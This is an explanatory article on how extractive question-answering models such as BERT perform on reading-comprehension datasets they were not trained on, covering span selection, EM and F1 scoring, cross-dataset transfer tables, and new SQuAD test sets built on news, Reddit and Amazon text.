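# How reading-comprehension models perform on datasets they were not trained on, and which questions they fail

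## How extractive reading comprehension works and how its datasets differ

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. In the extractive version, the answer must be a span, a continuous stretch of words in the passage, and the model only marks where the span begins and ends. The best-known extractive dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had online workers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers.

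By 2020 models had overtaken the human score on SQuAD, but a model trained on SQuAD can score much lower on another dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a model on SQuAD that scored 75.6 out of 100 on held-out SQuAD questions but 41.1 on NewsQA, a dataset in the same format built on CNN articles. NewsQA is also harder, since a model trained on it scored only 60.1. The SQuAD-trained model scored 19 points below that because its training examples came from a different dataset. In this experiment, SQuAD is the source dataset, with in-domain questions, and NewsQA is the target dataset, with out-of-domain questions.

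### How a model picks a span

Most experiments on this problem between 2019 and 2022 use BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is first trained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, largely by predicting hidden words. A second, much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task using examples of that task. Fine-tuning for SQuAD takes about half an hour on specialised hardware.

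The model receives the question and the passage as one sequence, with a marker at the very start and a separator between the two. The sequence consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the smaller version) that depends on every other token in the sequence, so the vector for a word in the passage already reflects the question. Fine-tuning for span selection adds only two new vectors of the same size, S for starts and E for ends. If Tᵢ is the vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts at i is

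P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

and the same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends there. Training raises these two probabilities at the correct positions.

The model picks the start and end positions whose probabilities have the highest product, considering only pairs in which the end does not come before the start. Devlin and colleagues instead add the raw scores, S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ. This ranks the spans in a passage identically, because the logarithm of the product differs from the sum by the same amount for every span. For example, if a passage contains "King Charles III" and the model gives "King" a start probability of 0.4, "Charles" a start probability of 0.5 and "III" an end probability of 0.9, the product is 0.36 for "King Charles III" and 0.45 for "Charles III", so the model returns "Charles III".

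In an average SQuAD passage of 137 tokens, the model must choose among 9,453 possible spans. It cannot join words from two places in the passage or condense a paragraph into a phrase, and the procedure has no separate step for checking whether a candidate meets each condition in the question. In its basic form, the model also returns a span even when the passage contains no answer. For datasets with unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues let the marker at the start of the sequence stand for "no answer" and compare its score with that of the best span.

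### Passages longer than the model can read

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, including the question, so researchers use a sliding window to split longer documents into overlapping sections. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) describes this method for Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google queries with whole Wikipedia pages. Each window contains the question followed by as much of the page as fits within 512 tokens, and the page text in each window starts 128 tokens after the start of the previous one. This yields about 30 windows per page. BERT processes each window independently, and the system returns the highest-scoring span from any of them.

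The method can separate facts that the model must combine to answer a question. If one fact is in the first paragraph of a page and the other is 600 tokens below it, no window contains both, so the model never processes them together.

The scores of different windows must also be comparable, but the formula above compares positions only within one window. Around 98% of the windows that Alberti and colleagues generated for training contained no answer. They kept one in fifty of these, trained the model to point to the opening marker when the answer was missing, and ranked spans by how far each score exceeded the marker's. Other groups used a simpler method, including Talmor and Berant (2019), who compared ten datasets in *MultiQA* and computed the training signal only from windows that contain the answer. Their model is therefore not trained to give low scores to windows without an answer,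 yet at test time these compete with the window that contains it.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard, and both compare strings of words. Before the comparison, the scoring rules that MRQA (2019) published for its competition, following SQuAD's, put the text in lower case, strip punctuation, delete "a", "an" and "the", and reduce runs of spaces to one. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are then identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

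F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Partial credit seems fair in an example from Sen and Saffari, where the model selects "Charles III" and the reference answer is "King Charles III". Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. Two of the three reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/3. F1 is therefore 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, while the exact-match score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the highest F1 among them. The overall F1 is the average across all questions.

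People do not reach 100 on either measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer to each SQuAD test question as a prediction and the other workers' answers as references, and obtained 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches arose because one worker included inessential words that another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used another method and estimated human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, so a claim that a model has passed human performance depends on which estimate it is compared with.

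F1 ignores meaning and word order. In DuoRC, a dataset of questions about film plots, one question has the answer "using his wife's gun" based on one plot summary and "with Dana's handgun" based on another. Dana is the wife, but the two answers share no words after normalisation, so F1 is zero.

### The datasets

The table lists the datasets that recur in this literature. The lengths are average tokens per passage, which Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) report in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* after converting the datasets to a common format. Some original documents are much longer.

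| Dataset | Text | Who wrote the questions | Passage length | Did the writer see the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 137 | Yes |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | Crowd workers | 599 | Only headline and summary points |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | Google users | 153 | No |
| TriviaQA | Web pages | Trivia enthusiasts | 784 | No |
| SearchQA | Google snippets | *Jeopardy!* quiz show | 749 | No |
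| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 232 | Yes, two paragraphs |
| RACE | English exams in China | Teachers | 349 | Yes |
| DuoRC | Film plots from IMDb | Crowd workers | 681 | No, another plot of the same film |
| DROP | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 243 | Yes |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | Templates | 30 | No |
| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | Biomedical experts | 248 | No |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Web snippets | Crowd workers rephrasing database queries | 583 | No |

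Fisch and colleagues name three ways in which such datasets differ: in their passages, in their questions, and in the relation between the two.

Passages vary in style as well as length. SQuAD's are paragraphs of finished encyclopedic prose, while *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) pairs each *Jeopardy!* clue with about 50 Google snippets, which average 37 tokens and often break off mid-sentence. BERT's initial training text was closer to SQuAD's, with about three quarters of the words coming from English Wikipedia.

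The average question length ranges from 8 tokens in NewsQA to 22 in HotpotQA, and the form of the questions depends on their source. Google users type short queries. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected questions from quiz websites, where trivia enthusiasts pack several clues into one sentence. A given document may not mention all of those clues. RelationExtraction fills templates such as "Where was x educated at?" with names. Teachers write exam questions to test whether students have understood a text. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, found that 59.2% of RACE questions require some reasoning within or across sentences, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD, though different people labelled the two datasets.

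Datasets differ in how much wording their questions share with the passages, which is easy to miss without comparing the two. Workers who can see the paragraph while writing a question tend to borrow its words. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this in SQuAD by reminding workers to use their own words and disabling copy and paste. Even so, when Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions by hand, they judged that simple word matching was enough to answer 39.8% of them. For their own dataset, NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a headline and summary points, the share was 32.7%.

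DuoRC offers a cleaner comparison, since it puts the same questions to two texts. Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues (2018), in *DuoRC*, asked one group of workers to write questions from a film's Wikipedia plot and a second group to answer them from the longer IMDb plot. With the Wikipedia plot, the names and things mentioned in both question and answer were present in the passage in 58.8% of cases. With the IMDb plot the figure fell to 12.3%. The wording of the questions had not changed at all, so a reader that relies on matching words loses most of its footing merely because the question came from another text. (MRQA uses only the IMDb version.)

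Datasets also differ in how much of the text a question needs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* by showing workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that draw on both. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first find out that he is Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke's birthday. Questions that combine facts from two or more places are called multi-hop questions. The dataset is still used with large language models, for example in *KGCaRe* (2026), which includes an evaluation on 500 of its questions.

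The boundaries are not sharp. Joshi and colleagues class NewsQA's questions as dependent on the passage, because the summary points come with the article, whereas Fisch and colleagues class them as independent. Talmor and Berant keep the language of the document and of the question as factors, but their third factor is the phenomenon that a dataset tests, such as multi-hop reasoning or, in DROP, reasoning with quantities. This seems a useful addition, because two datasets, such as SQuAD and DROP, can share a text source and a collection method but require different skills.

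### Turning 18 datasets into one format

Testing a single model on many datasets requires making the datasets compatible. The most widely used conversion comes from the 2019 MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) competition, whose organisers, Fisch and colleagues, converted 18 datasets. Entrants could train on six (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions), received sample questions from six more, and learned nothing in advance about the last six. The final ranking used only the twelve datasets outside the training set.

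The format requires that the answer occur word for word in the passage and that the passage fit into 800 tokens. The organisers joined multiple documents end to end, cut off everything after the 800th token, and dropped questions whose answer no longer appeared. They also left out unanswerable questions, because automatically generating them for the datasets that had none had produced too much noise.

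Multiple-choice datasets needed more changes. The organisers kept the correct option if its text occurred in the passage, deleted the other options, and removed questions that make no sense without them, such as those that begin "which of the following". For RACE they also removed questions in the form of a sentence with a blank. Deleting the options can leave a question with more than one defensible answer. The rules against blanks and for verbatim answers also tend to exclude questions about a whole passage, for which Lai and colleagues give "The main idea of this passage is" followed by a blank as a typical RACE example. Similarly, Talmor and Berant could use only 33,573 of DROP's roughly 96,000 questions in span form. The converted datasets therefore under-represent the questions that fit the span format worst, so scores on them probably overstate how well a model would handle the originals.

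Some of the training answers are also unreliable. For TriviaQA and SearchQA, nobody marked the answer in the text. The conversion marks every occurrence of the answer string, on the assumption that a passage containing the string also answers the question. Joshi and colleagues had a person check a sample of TriviaQA's web documents, which contained the necessary facts for 75.4% of the questions. For the rest, a model learns to select the right words from a text that doesn't support them as the answer.

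In other cases the conversion made the task easier. The original HotpotQA mixes the two relevant paragraphs with eight irrelevant ones, which the MRQA organisers removed. For Natural Questions, they replaced the full Wikipedia page with the passage an annotator had identified as containing the answer. Alberti and colleagues' model, which had to search the full page and detect pages with no answer, reached 52.7 F1 on short answers. The larger of the organisers' two BERT baselines reached 79.8 F1 on the converted version. The organisers warned entrants to expect different scores from those in earlier work on the same datasets.

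## Transfer tables: training on one dataset and testing on the others

When several datasets share a format, researchers can train one model on each and test every model on all of them. The scores form a transfer table, with a row for each source dataset and a column for each target. Only the training data vary within a column, so the natural baseline is the score of the model trained on the target dataset. Talmor and Berant published the larger of the two main tables in 2019, and Sen and Saffari published the smaller one in 2020.

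### The two designs

Talmor and Berant trained on SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and two versions of TriviaQA, one with Wikipedia pages and one with Google snippets. They took 75,000 examples from each so that none had an advantage from size. They tested on all of these and on five smaller datasets: ComplexWebQuestions, DROP, CQ (about 2,000 Google queries), ComQA (questions from the website WikiAnswers) and WikiHop, whose questions are a name paired with a database relation rather than a sentence. The table has eleven columns for ten datasets because TriviaQA appears twice.

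DocQA and the smaller version of BERT went through the same procedure. DocQA is a 2018 model that starts from pretrained vectors for single words and has to learn nearly everything else from the question-answering examples. The scores are exact match on the development questions, which dataset builders publish but keep out of the training data.

Sen and Saffari trained only BERT and scored it with F1. They used each of five datasets for both training and testing: SQuAD, TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages, Natural Questions, NewsQA and QuAC. QuAC comes from conversations in which one worker asks questions about a Wikipedia article and another answers by selecting text from it. Its answers average 14 words, compared with two to four in the other datasets. Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns of each conversation, which probably makes some questions impossible to interpret. They did not equalise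 the sizes of the training sets, which range from about 84,000 to 130,000 examples. The biggest difference from the earlier study is that all five datasets include unanswerable questions.

### How far scores fall

This part of Talmor and Berant's table gives BERT's exact-match scores on the large datasets, using the snippet version of TriviaQA.

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
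|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | – | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | – | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | – | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | – | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | – |
| The target itself | 78.0 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 60.7 | 24.2 |

The NewsQA-trained model scores 60.4 on SQuAD, which is 77% of the 78.0 scored by the model trained on SQuAD itself. Across all columns, the best model trained on another dataset scores on average 31.5% lower than the model trained on the target dataset (as a share of the latter's score, not in points). The shortfall is 12% on the snippet version of TriviaQA, where the best outside source is SearchQA, and 76% on WikiHop. On CQ, the model trained on TriviaQA snippets scores 35.4, higher than the 30.8 of CQ's own model, because CQ has only 1,300 training examples. Without CQ, the average shortfall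 rises to about 37%.

Even this is a best case, because it uses the best source for each target, and nobody knows which source is best before testing. Models trained on the five outside sources average 42.0 on SQuAD.

BERT scored 21.2% higher than DocQA on average on unseen datasets. Talmor and Berant attribute this to BERT's pretraining, noting that the gain is large on news and Wikipedia text and small on web snippets. The score rose from 41.9 to 60.4 for transfer from NewsQA to SQuAD, but only from 38.5 to 39.2 for transfer from TriviaQA snippets to SearchQA. This pattern is consistent with BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia, although the two models also differ in architecture. BERT also raised the scores of models trained on the target datasets themselves. Excluding CQ, the average shortfall relative to those models was about 40% for DocQA and 37% for BERT. BERT therefore scored higher nearly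 everywhere but depended on its source dataset almost as much as DocQA did.

Sen and Saffari's table, in F1, looks similar at first sight.

| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
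| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

In every column, the model trained on the target dataset scores well above the others. Sen and Saffari also state that all models perform worse outside their own dataset, but this is not quite true when comparing one model's scores across a row. The QuAC-trained model scores 39.4 on SQuAD and only 33.3 on QuAC, because QuAC, at least without its conversations, is a much harder test.

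The unanswerable questions make the SQuAD column hard to interpret. *Question* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison on the same 11,873 development questions, reports that 5,945 of them have no answer. A program that always replied "no answer" would therefore score 50.1. The four models trained on other datasets score between 39.4 and 53.5. They surely find some correct spans, but the column gives no evidence that they do much better overall than that program. Sen and Saffari took the relatively high SQuAD scores as a sign that it is an easier test than QuAC. For models trained on other datasets, part of that ease may be the credit for abstaining.

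Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly. At least three did so on over half of the questions in SQuAD and Natural Questions and on almost half of those in TriviaQA. QuAC and NewsQA had more questions that only one model, or none, got right. More models answered a question correctly when a larger share of its words also occurred in the passage. But when the question was unanswerable, fewer models recognised that there was no answer if that share was large.

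One would expect this result if the models relied on a shortcut, using a surface cue to find the answer without understanding the passage. Here the cue would be words shared by the question and the passage, which help the models when the passage contains an answer but mislead them when it doesn't. The result is a correlation, though, and questions that repeat the passage's words may be easier for other reasons. Sen and Saffari test this more directly by altering the questions and passages.

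### Measuring how close two datasets are

Talmor and Berant turned their table into a measure of similarity. Let P₁₂ be the score of a model trained on dataset D₁ and tested on D₂, and let P₁ and P₂ be the scores of the two datasets' own models. Then

F(D₁, D₂) = P₁₂ / P₂ + P₂₁ / P₁

Each term is the share of the target's own score that survives the move. Two interchangeable datasets would give about 2, and two datasets with no transfer at all would give 0. For SQuAD and NewsQA:

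31.8 / 46.0 + 60.4 / 78.0 = 0.69 + 0.77 ≈ 1.47

For SQuAD and SearchQA:

8.4 / 52.2 + 23.3 / 78.0 = 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46

The closest pair among the large datasets is SearchQA and the snippet version of TriviaQA, with a score of 1.63. Both pair trivia questions with web snippets. For the small datasets, which were used only as targets, the formula doubles the single available term.

Talmor and Berant mapped the datasets by treating F as the pull of a spring between each pair and running a physical simulation until it settled. The snippet datasets clustered, as did the Wikipedia datasets and the datasets with crowd-written questions about articles and paragraphs. WikiHop and DROP lay far from the rest.

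Dividing by the score of a model trained on the target dataset is sensible, because raw scores depend on how hard the target is. But the ratio is misleading when that model is weak. CQ has a tiny training set, so a model trained on it scores only 30.8 on CQ, while one trained on TriviaQA snippets scores 35.4. The similarity between the two datasets therefore comes out at 2 × 35.4 / 30.8 = 2.30, higher than the 2 that identical datasets would get.

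The sum also doesn't show how transfer differs between the two directions. A HotpotQA-trained model gets 70% of the SQuAD-trained model's score on SQuAD, while a SQuAD-trained model gets 49% of the HotpotQA-trained model's score on HotpotQA. In Sen and Saffari's table, the NewsQA-trained model gets 65% of the TriviaQA-trained model's score on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA-trained model gets only 17% of the NewsQA-trained model's score on NewsQA.

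One possible explanation is that harder datasets teach more. A model that has learned to combine two paragraphs can presumably also find a fact in one, but the reverse doesn't follow. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports a similar case in a modern language model, for the narrower skill of judging whether a text is sufficient to answer a question. For each of five datasets, it computes the difference between the model's average internal state on sufficient and on insufficient texts, then uses that difference to sort examples from the other four. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no other source scored above 0.830 on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, which made it the hardest target. Yet in the 7-billion-parameter model MuSiQue was the best source, scoring at least 0.916 on all four others.

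But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. QuAC is the hardest target in Sen and Saffari's table, yet on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the model trained on QuAC does worst of those trained on a different dataset. A dataset can also be hard because its questions are unclear out of context, and training on such questions probably teaches a model little.

### Three proposed causes

Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to three factors: the language of the text, the language of the questions and the phenomenon tested. The evidence is better for some of these factors than for others.

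The transfer tables give the clearest evidence about the effect of the text, because TriviaQA pairs the same questions with three kinds of text (Wikipedia pages, Google snippets and Bing snippets). On Google snippets, a model trained on Wikipedia pages scores 48.4, compared with 60.7 for a model trained on Google snippets. On Wikipedia pages, the model trained on Google snippets scores 43.3, compared with 50.1 for the model trained on Wikipedia pages. Switching between pages and snippets therefore lowers the score by 14% to 20%. Switching from Google to Bing snippets doesn't lower it: on Bing snippets, the model trained on Google snippets scores 53.6, compared with 53.1 for the model trained on Bing snippets. Because the questions are the same, they don't explain the drop between pages and snippets, but differences in length, layout or language could.

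WikiHop is the main case for the effect of question language. It resembles HotpotQA in its text and in the reasoning it requires, yet a model trained on HotpotQA scores 10.2 on it, while one trained on WikiHop scores 52.9. Talmor and Berant attribute the gap to WikiHop's artificial questions. When they further trained models from other datasets on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples, the best score rose from 12.6 to about 50. They concluded that the models were already capable of the task and had failed only because the questions were unfamiliar. It seems right that the models were already capable, but less certain that unfamiliar questions were the only obstacle, because 15,000 examples also teach a model other things about the dataset, such as what its answers tend to look like.

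The evidence for the phenomenon comes largely from DROP, which differs from SQuAD mainly in the skills it requires. The model trained on SQuAD scores 5.5 on DROP, but the model trained on DROP itself scores only 17.9, partly because Talmor and Berant trained only on the questions in span form, about 35% of the dataset, and tested on the whole development set. If the development set has a similar mix, a model that can only select spans would score around 35 even if it answered every span question correctly. Low scores in this column therefore reflect both weak arithmetic and questions whose answers the model cannot produce.

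Talmor and Berant also say that performance drops further with each of the three differences. Their table supports this only loosely. SQuAD and SearchQA differ in text and questions and have a similarity of 0.46. HotpotQA and SearchQA also differ in the reasoning they test, so their similarity should be lower, but it is 0.59. One possible reason, outside the three factors, is that each HotpotQA question in this experiment came with ten paragraphs from a search system, which is more like SearchQA's collection of snippets than SQuAD's single paragraph is.

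Any two datasets differ in many ways at once, so a transfer table can't show how much each difference contributes to a drop in score, such as the drop on SQuAD from 78.0 for the model trained on SQuAD to 23.3 for the one trained on SearchQA. Measuring each difference's effect requires changing one property and holding the others fixed, as the TriviaQA comparison nearly does.

A second weakness is that the highest score a model can be expected to reach differs between datasets. On NewsQA, human readers scored 46.5 exact match by the dataset builders' own measurement, and BERT trained on NewsQA roughly equalled them with 46.0. A raw score of 40 is therefore much better there than on SQuAD, where the human score is 77.0. This makes a table very hard to interpret unless it includes the scores of models trained on each target dataset. Muneeb, Ascher and Bakht (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of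 47 Context-Based Question Answer Models Across 8 Diverse Datasets*, ran ready-made models on eight datasets. Their best model, which had trained on SQuAD, scored 96% on a set of biomedical questions and 11% on QuAC. Because the comparison included no models trained for each target, we cannot tell how much of that difference is a failure to transfer.

### Mixing sources and adding examples

If each source fits some targets and not others, one remedy is to mix them. Talmor and Berant took 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, which keeps the total at 75,000. On the five small datasets, this mixture came within 3.7% of the best single source on average, so one can use it without guessing the right source in advance.

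Increasing the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised scores on the small datasets by 26% on average, but most of that gain came from DROP.

| Target | 37,000 examples | 375,000 examples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQ | 30.9 | 36.1 | 17% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 17.7 | 20.7 | 17% |
| ComQA | 28.4 | 31.3 | 10% |
| WikiHop | 12.3 | 13.3 | 8% |
| DROP | 6.3 | 11.3 | 79% |

Without DROP, the average gain from ten times the data is 13%, or about three points. Scores at the intermediate sizes also rise and fall by about a point, which suggests that differences that small mean little.

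Training on a modest number of examples from the target dataset helps far more. The SearchQA-trained model scores 23.3 on SQuAD, and 70.2 after further training on up to 15,000 SQuAD examples. A model trained only on those SQuAD examples scores 70.1, so the 75,000 SearchQA examples made almost no difference. Training first on NewsQA, which is closer to SQuAD, gives 72.1. Across the eleven columns, training first on the best other dataset improved BERT's score by an average of 7%.

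Training first on another dataset reduces the number of labelled target examples a model needs. Talmor and Berant found that a model trained only on the target dataset needed 86% of its 75,000 examples to reach 95% of the score it gets from all of them. A model first trained on another dataset needed 49%. When they trained on all five large datasets together, 30% of the examples from each was enough.

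They also trained the larger version of BERT on the full mixture, set new records on five datasets, and concluded that the main bottleneck in many language tasks is the size of the dataset and not the model. Their results suggest that training coverage, meaning how well the training examples represent the questions and texts in the test, matters most. On WikiHop, ten times as much data from other sources added one point, while up to 15,000 of its own examples added 38. The low scores in the ComplexWebQuestions and DROP columns may also reflect poor coverage of particular types of question.

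### Large language models and the old columns

A large language model can answer reading-comprehension questions from instructions alone, so it has no single source dataset. Fischer and colleagues compared one such model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD. On SQuAD with unanswerable questions, RoBERTa scored 82.4 F1 and Llama scored 73.7. On 1,000 questions from each of five other datasets, Llama scored higher than every fine-tuned model on three. The comparison probably favors RoBERTa, because any extra words in a free-text answer lower its score.

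General models have since come close to the top scores on some of these datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, lists scores of 94.5 on SQuAD and 80.9 on DROP for its 32-billion-parameter base model. These results are not directly comparable with the 2019 tables, because the models write out their answers and so can give a number that is not in the passage. The datasets are also hard to call out-of-domain for a model trained on trillions of words from the web and a collection of question-answering data. The answer format can still distort the scores. In the same report, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scores 64.9 on SQuAD when it writes its own answer and 97.9 when it chooses from a list.

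Researchers still use the transfer design when their method includes training on a particular dataset. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a benchmark in which models are trained on SQuAD and tested on datasets including NewsQA and SearchQA. *GrepSeek* (2026) trains search agents, language models that search a large text collection for evidence before answering, on only Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and also tests them on six other datasets. Training on a mix of datasets seems to help here too. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), adding HotpotQA to Natural Questions raised a small agent's average score across seven datasets from 0.332 to 0.360 with the best training method, and from 0.303 to 0.312 with the standard one. HotpotQA is one of the seven, so some of the gain is in-domain.

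A large model fine-tuned on one dataset can still do worse on others. In *You Only Pass Once*, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from SQuAD to judge whether a text is sufficient was right on 89.2% of SQuAD questions and 75.6% of those in another dataset, RepLiQA. In *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a small version of Natural Questions. Its average on four general benchmarks, which do not test reading comprehension, dropped from 64.6 to 58.8. Even its accuracy on Natural Questions dropped, from 64.7 to 60.0. When they instead trained it on its own answers wherever those were correct, accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 67.1 and the general average fell only to 62.1. Gupta and colleagues think the reference answers caused the earlier drops, because their wording was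 too far from what the model would have written itself.

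## New test questions for SQuAD written on four kinds of text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They kept other differences from SQuAD as small as possible so that they could measure how much a change of text alone lowers a model's score. They tested over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new sets. They also wanted to know whether years of competition on SQuAD's original test set had inflated the scores on it.

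### Repeating the procedure

Miller and colleagues drew the new Wikipedia set from 48 articles on the list of 10,000 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used, excluding any already in SQuAD's training or development data. They used the text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The news articles date from 2015, the Reddit posts are from January 2016, and the reviews are of home and kitchen products. Miller and colleagues chose passages from each source to match the lengths of SQuAD's passages in characters. The Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions and the others have about 10,000 each.

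Crowd workers saw the same interface and instructions as SQuAD's original workers and earned the same hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. One worker wrote and answered up to five questions about a paragraph, and others supplied at least two more answers to each question. Workers were hired through a different platform because the original had closed, and each handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. If either change affected the results, scores should fall on the new Wikipedia set too, so that set serves as a check on the procedure.

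### Three parts of a gap in scores

Suppose a model does worse on a new test set S′ than on the old one, S. Let D and D′ be the distributions behind the two sets, meaning the full range of passages and questions that each procedure could have produced. L is the model's average loss, which one can read here as 100 minus F1. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The larger version of BERT scores 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on the Amazon set, so the left side is 7.3 − 19.2 = −11.9. The right side splits those 11.9 points into three parts.

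The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers keep the designs that score well on the test set, so a model may do better on the particular questions in S than on new questions of the same kind. The second is the distribution gap, the real change in performance from one kind of material to the other. The third is the error from randomly sampling S′. Nobody tuned a model to the new questions, so ordinary confidence intervals account for this error. On the new Wikipedia set, they average ±0.6 F1.

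On new Wikipedia text, the distribution of the new questions (D′) is nearly the same as that of the original test set (D), so any drop in score mainly reflects the adaptivity gap, the part caused by tuning models to a reused test set. Models lost only 1.5 F1 on average. A plot of new scores against old ones is almost perfectly straight, whereas it would flatten out at the top if the leaderboard had rewarded overfitting, because gains there would have stopped carrying over to new questions.

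Its slope is 0.92, though, so the best models do lose slightly more than the weakest. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while several models that score in the 70s on SQuAD lost nothing. Slightly less reliable reference answers in the new set seem a likelier cause than mild overfitting, because human readers, who had no leaderboard to tune to, also lost 2.7 points. When Miller and colleagues checked 1,894 of the set's questions by hand and removed faulty questions and answers, models gained 0.86 points on average. The same check on the Amazon set changed scores by less than 0.1, so bad questions don't explain the much larger drop there.

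### Scores of models and people

The human readers were three of the study's authors, all graduate students or postdocs. They practised on 500 SQuAD training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. On SQuAD they averaged 95.1 F1, well above the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had obtained from crowd workers who had not practised this way. By this standard, the best model on the leaderboard had only matched human performance.

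| F1 | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT (larger version) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Average drop, all models | – | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
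| Average drop, humans | – | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, compared with 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 for the human readers. Exact match fell further, by 5.75, 20.0 and 24.8 points. The human scores rule out the explanation that the Reddit and Amazon questions are unclear or have no single right answer, because people did about as well on them as on the new Wikipedia questions. The human readers were three trained researchers, who are not typical readers, but a model said to match people on SQuAD is also being compared with careful readers.

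The model averages depend on which models were entered in the competition. Many entries predate BERT, and these lost the most. BiDAF, a model from 2016, lost 21.0 points on the Amazon questions, while BERT lost 11.9.

BERT's score on the New York Times set is within 0.2 points of its score on new Wikipedia text, so news prose hardly affected it. In the transfer tables, a SQuAD-trained BERT scored 19 points lower on NewsQA than the model trained on NewsQA. Most of that gap therefore probably comes from NewsQA's longer passages and from question writers who had not read them, although the two studies used different versions of both BERT and SQuAD.

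### The straight line between old and new scores

On all four sets, a model's SQuAD score predicts its new score well. For each set, Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two scores. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

| New set | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 |
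| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means a model that scores one point higher on SQuAD tends to score 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews. Work on SQuAD therefore also improved results on other text, and the gap in points shrank as models improved.

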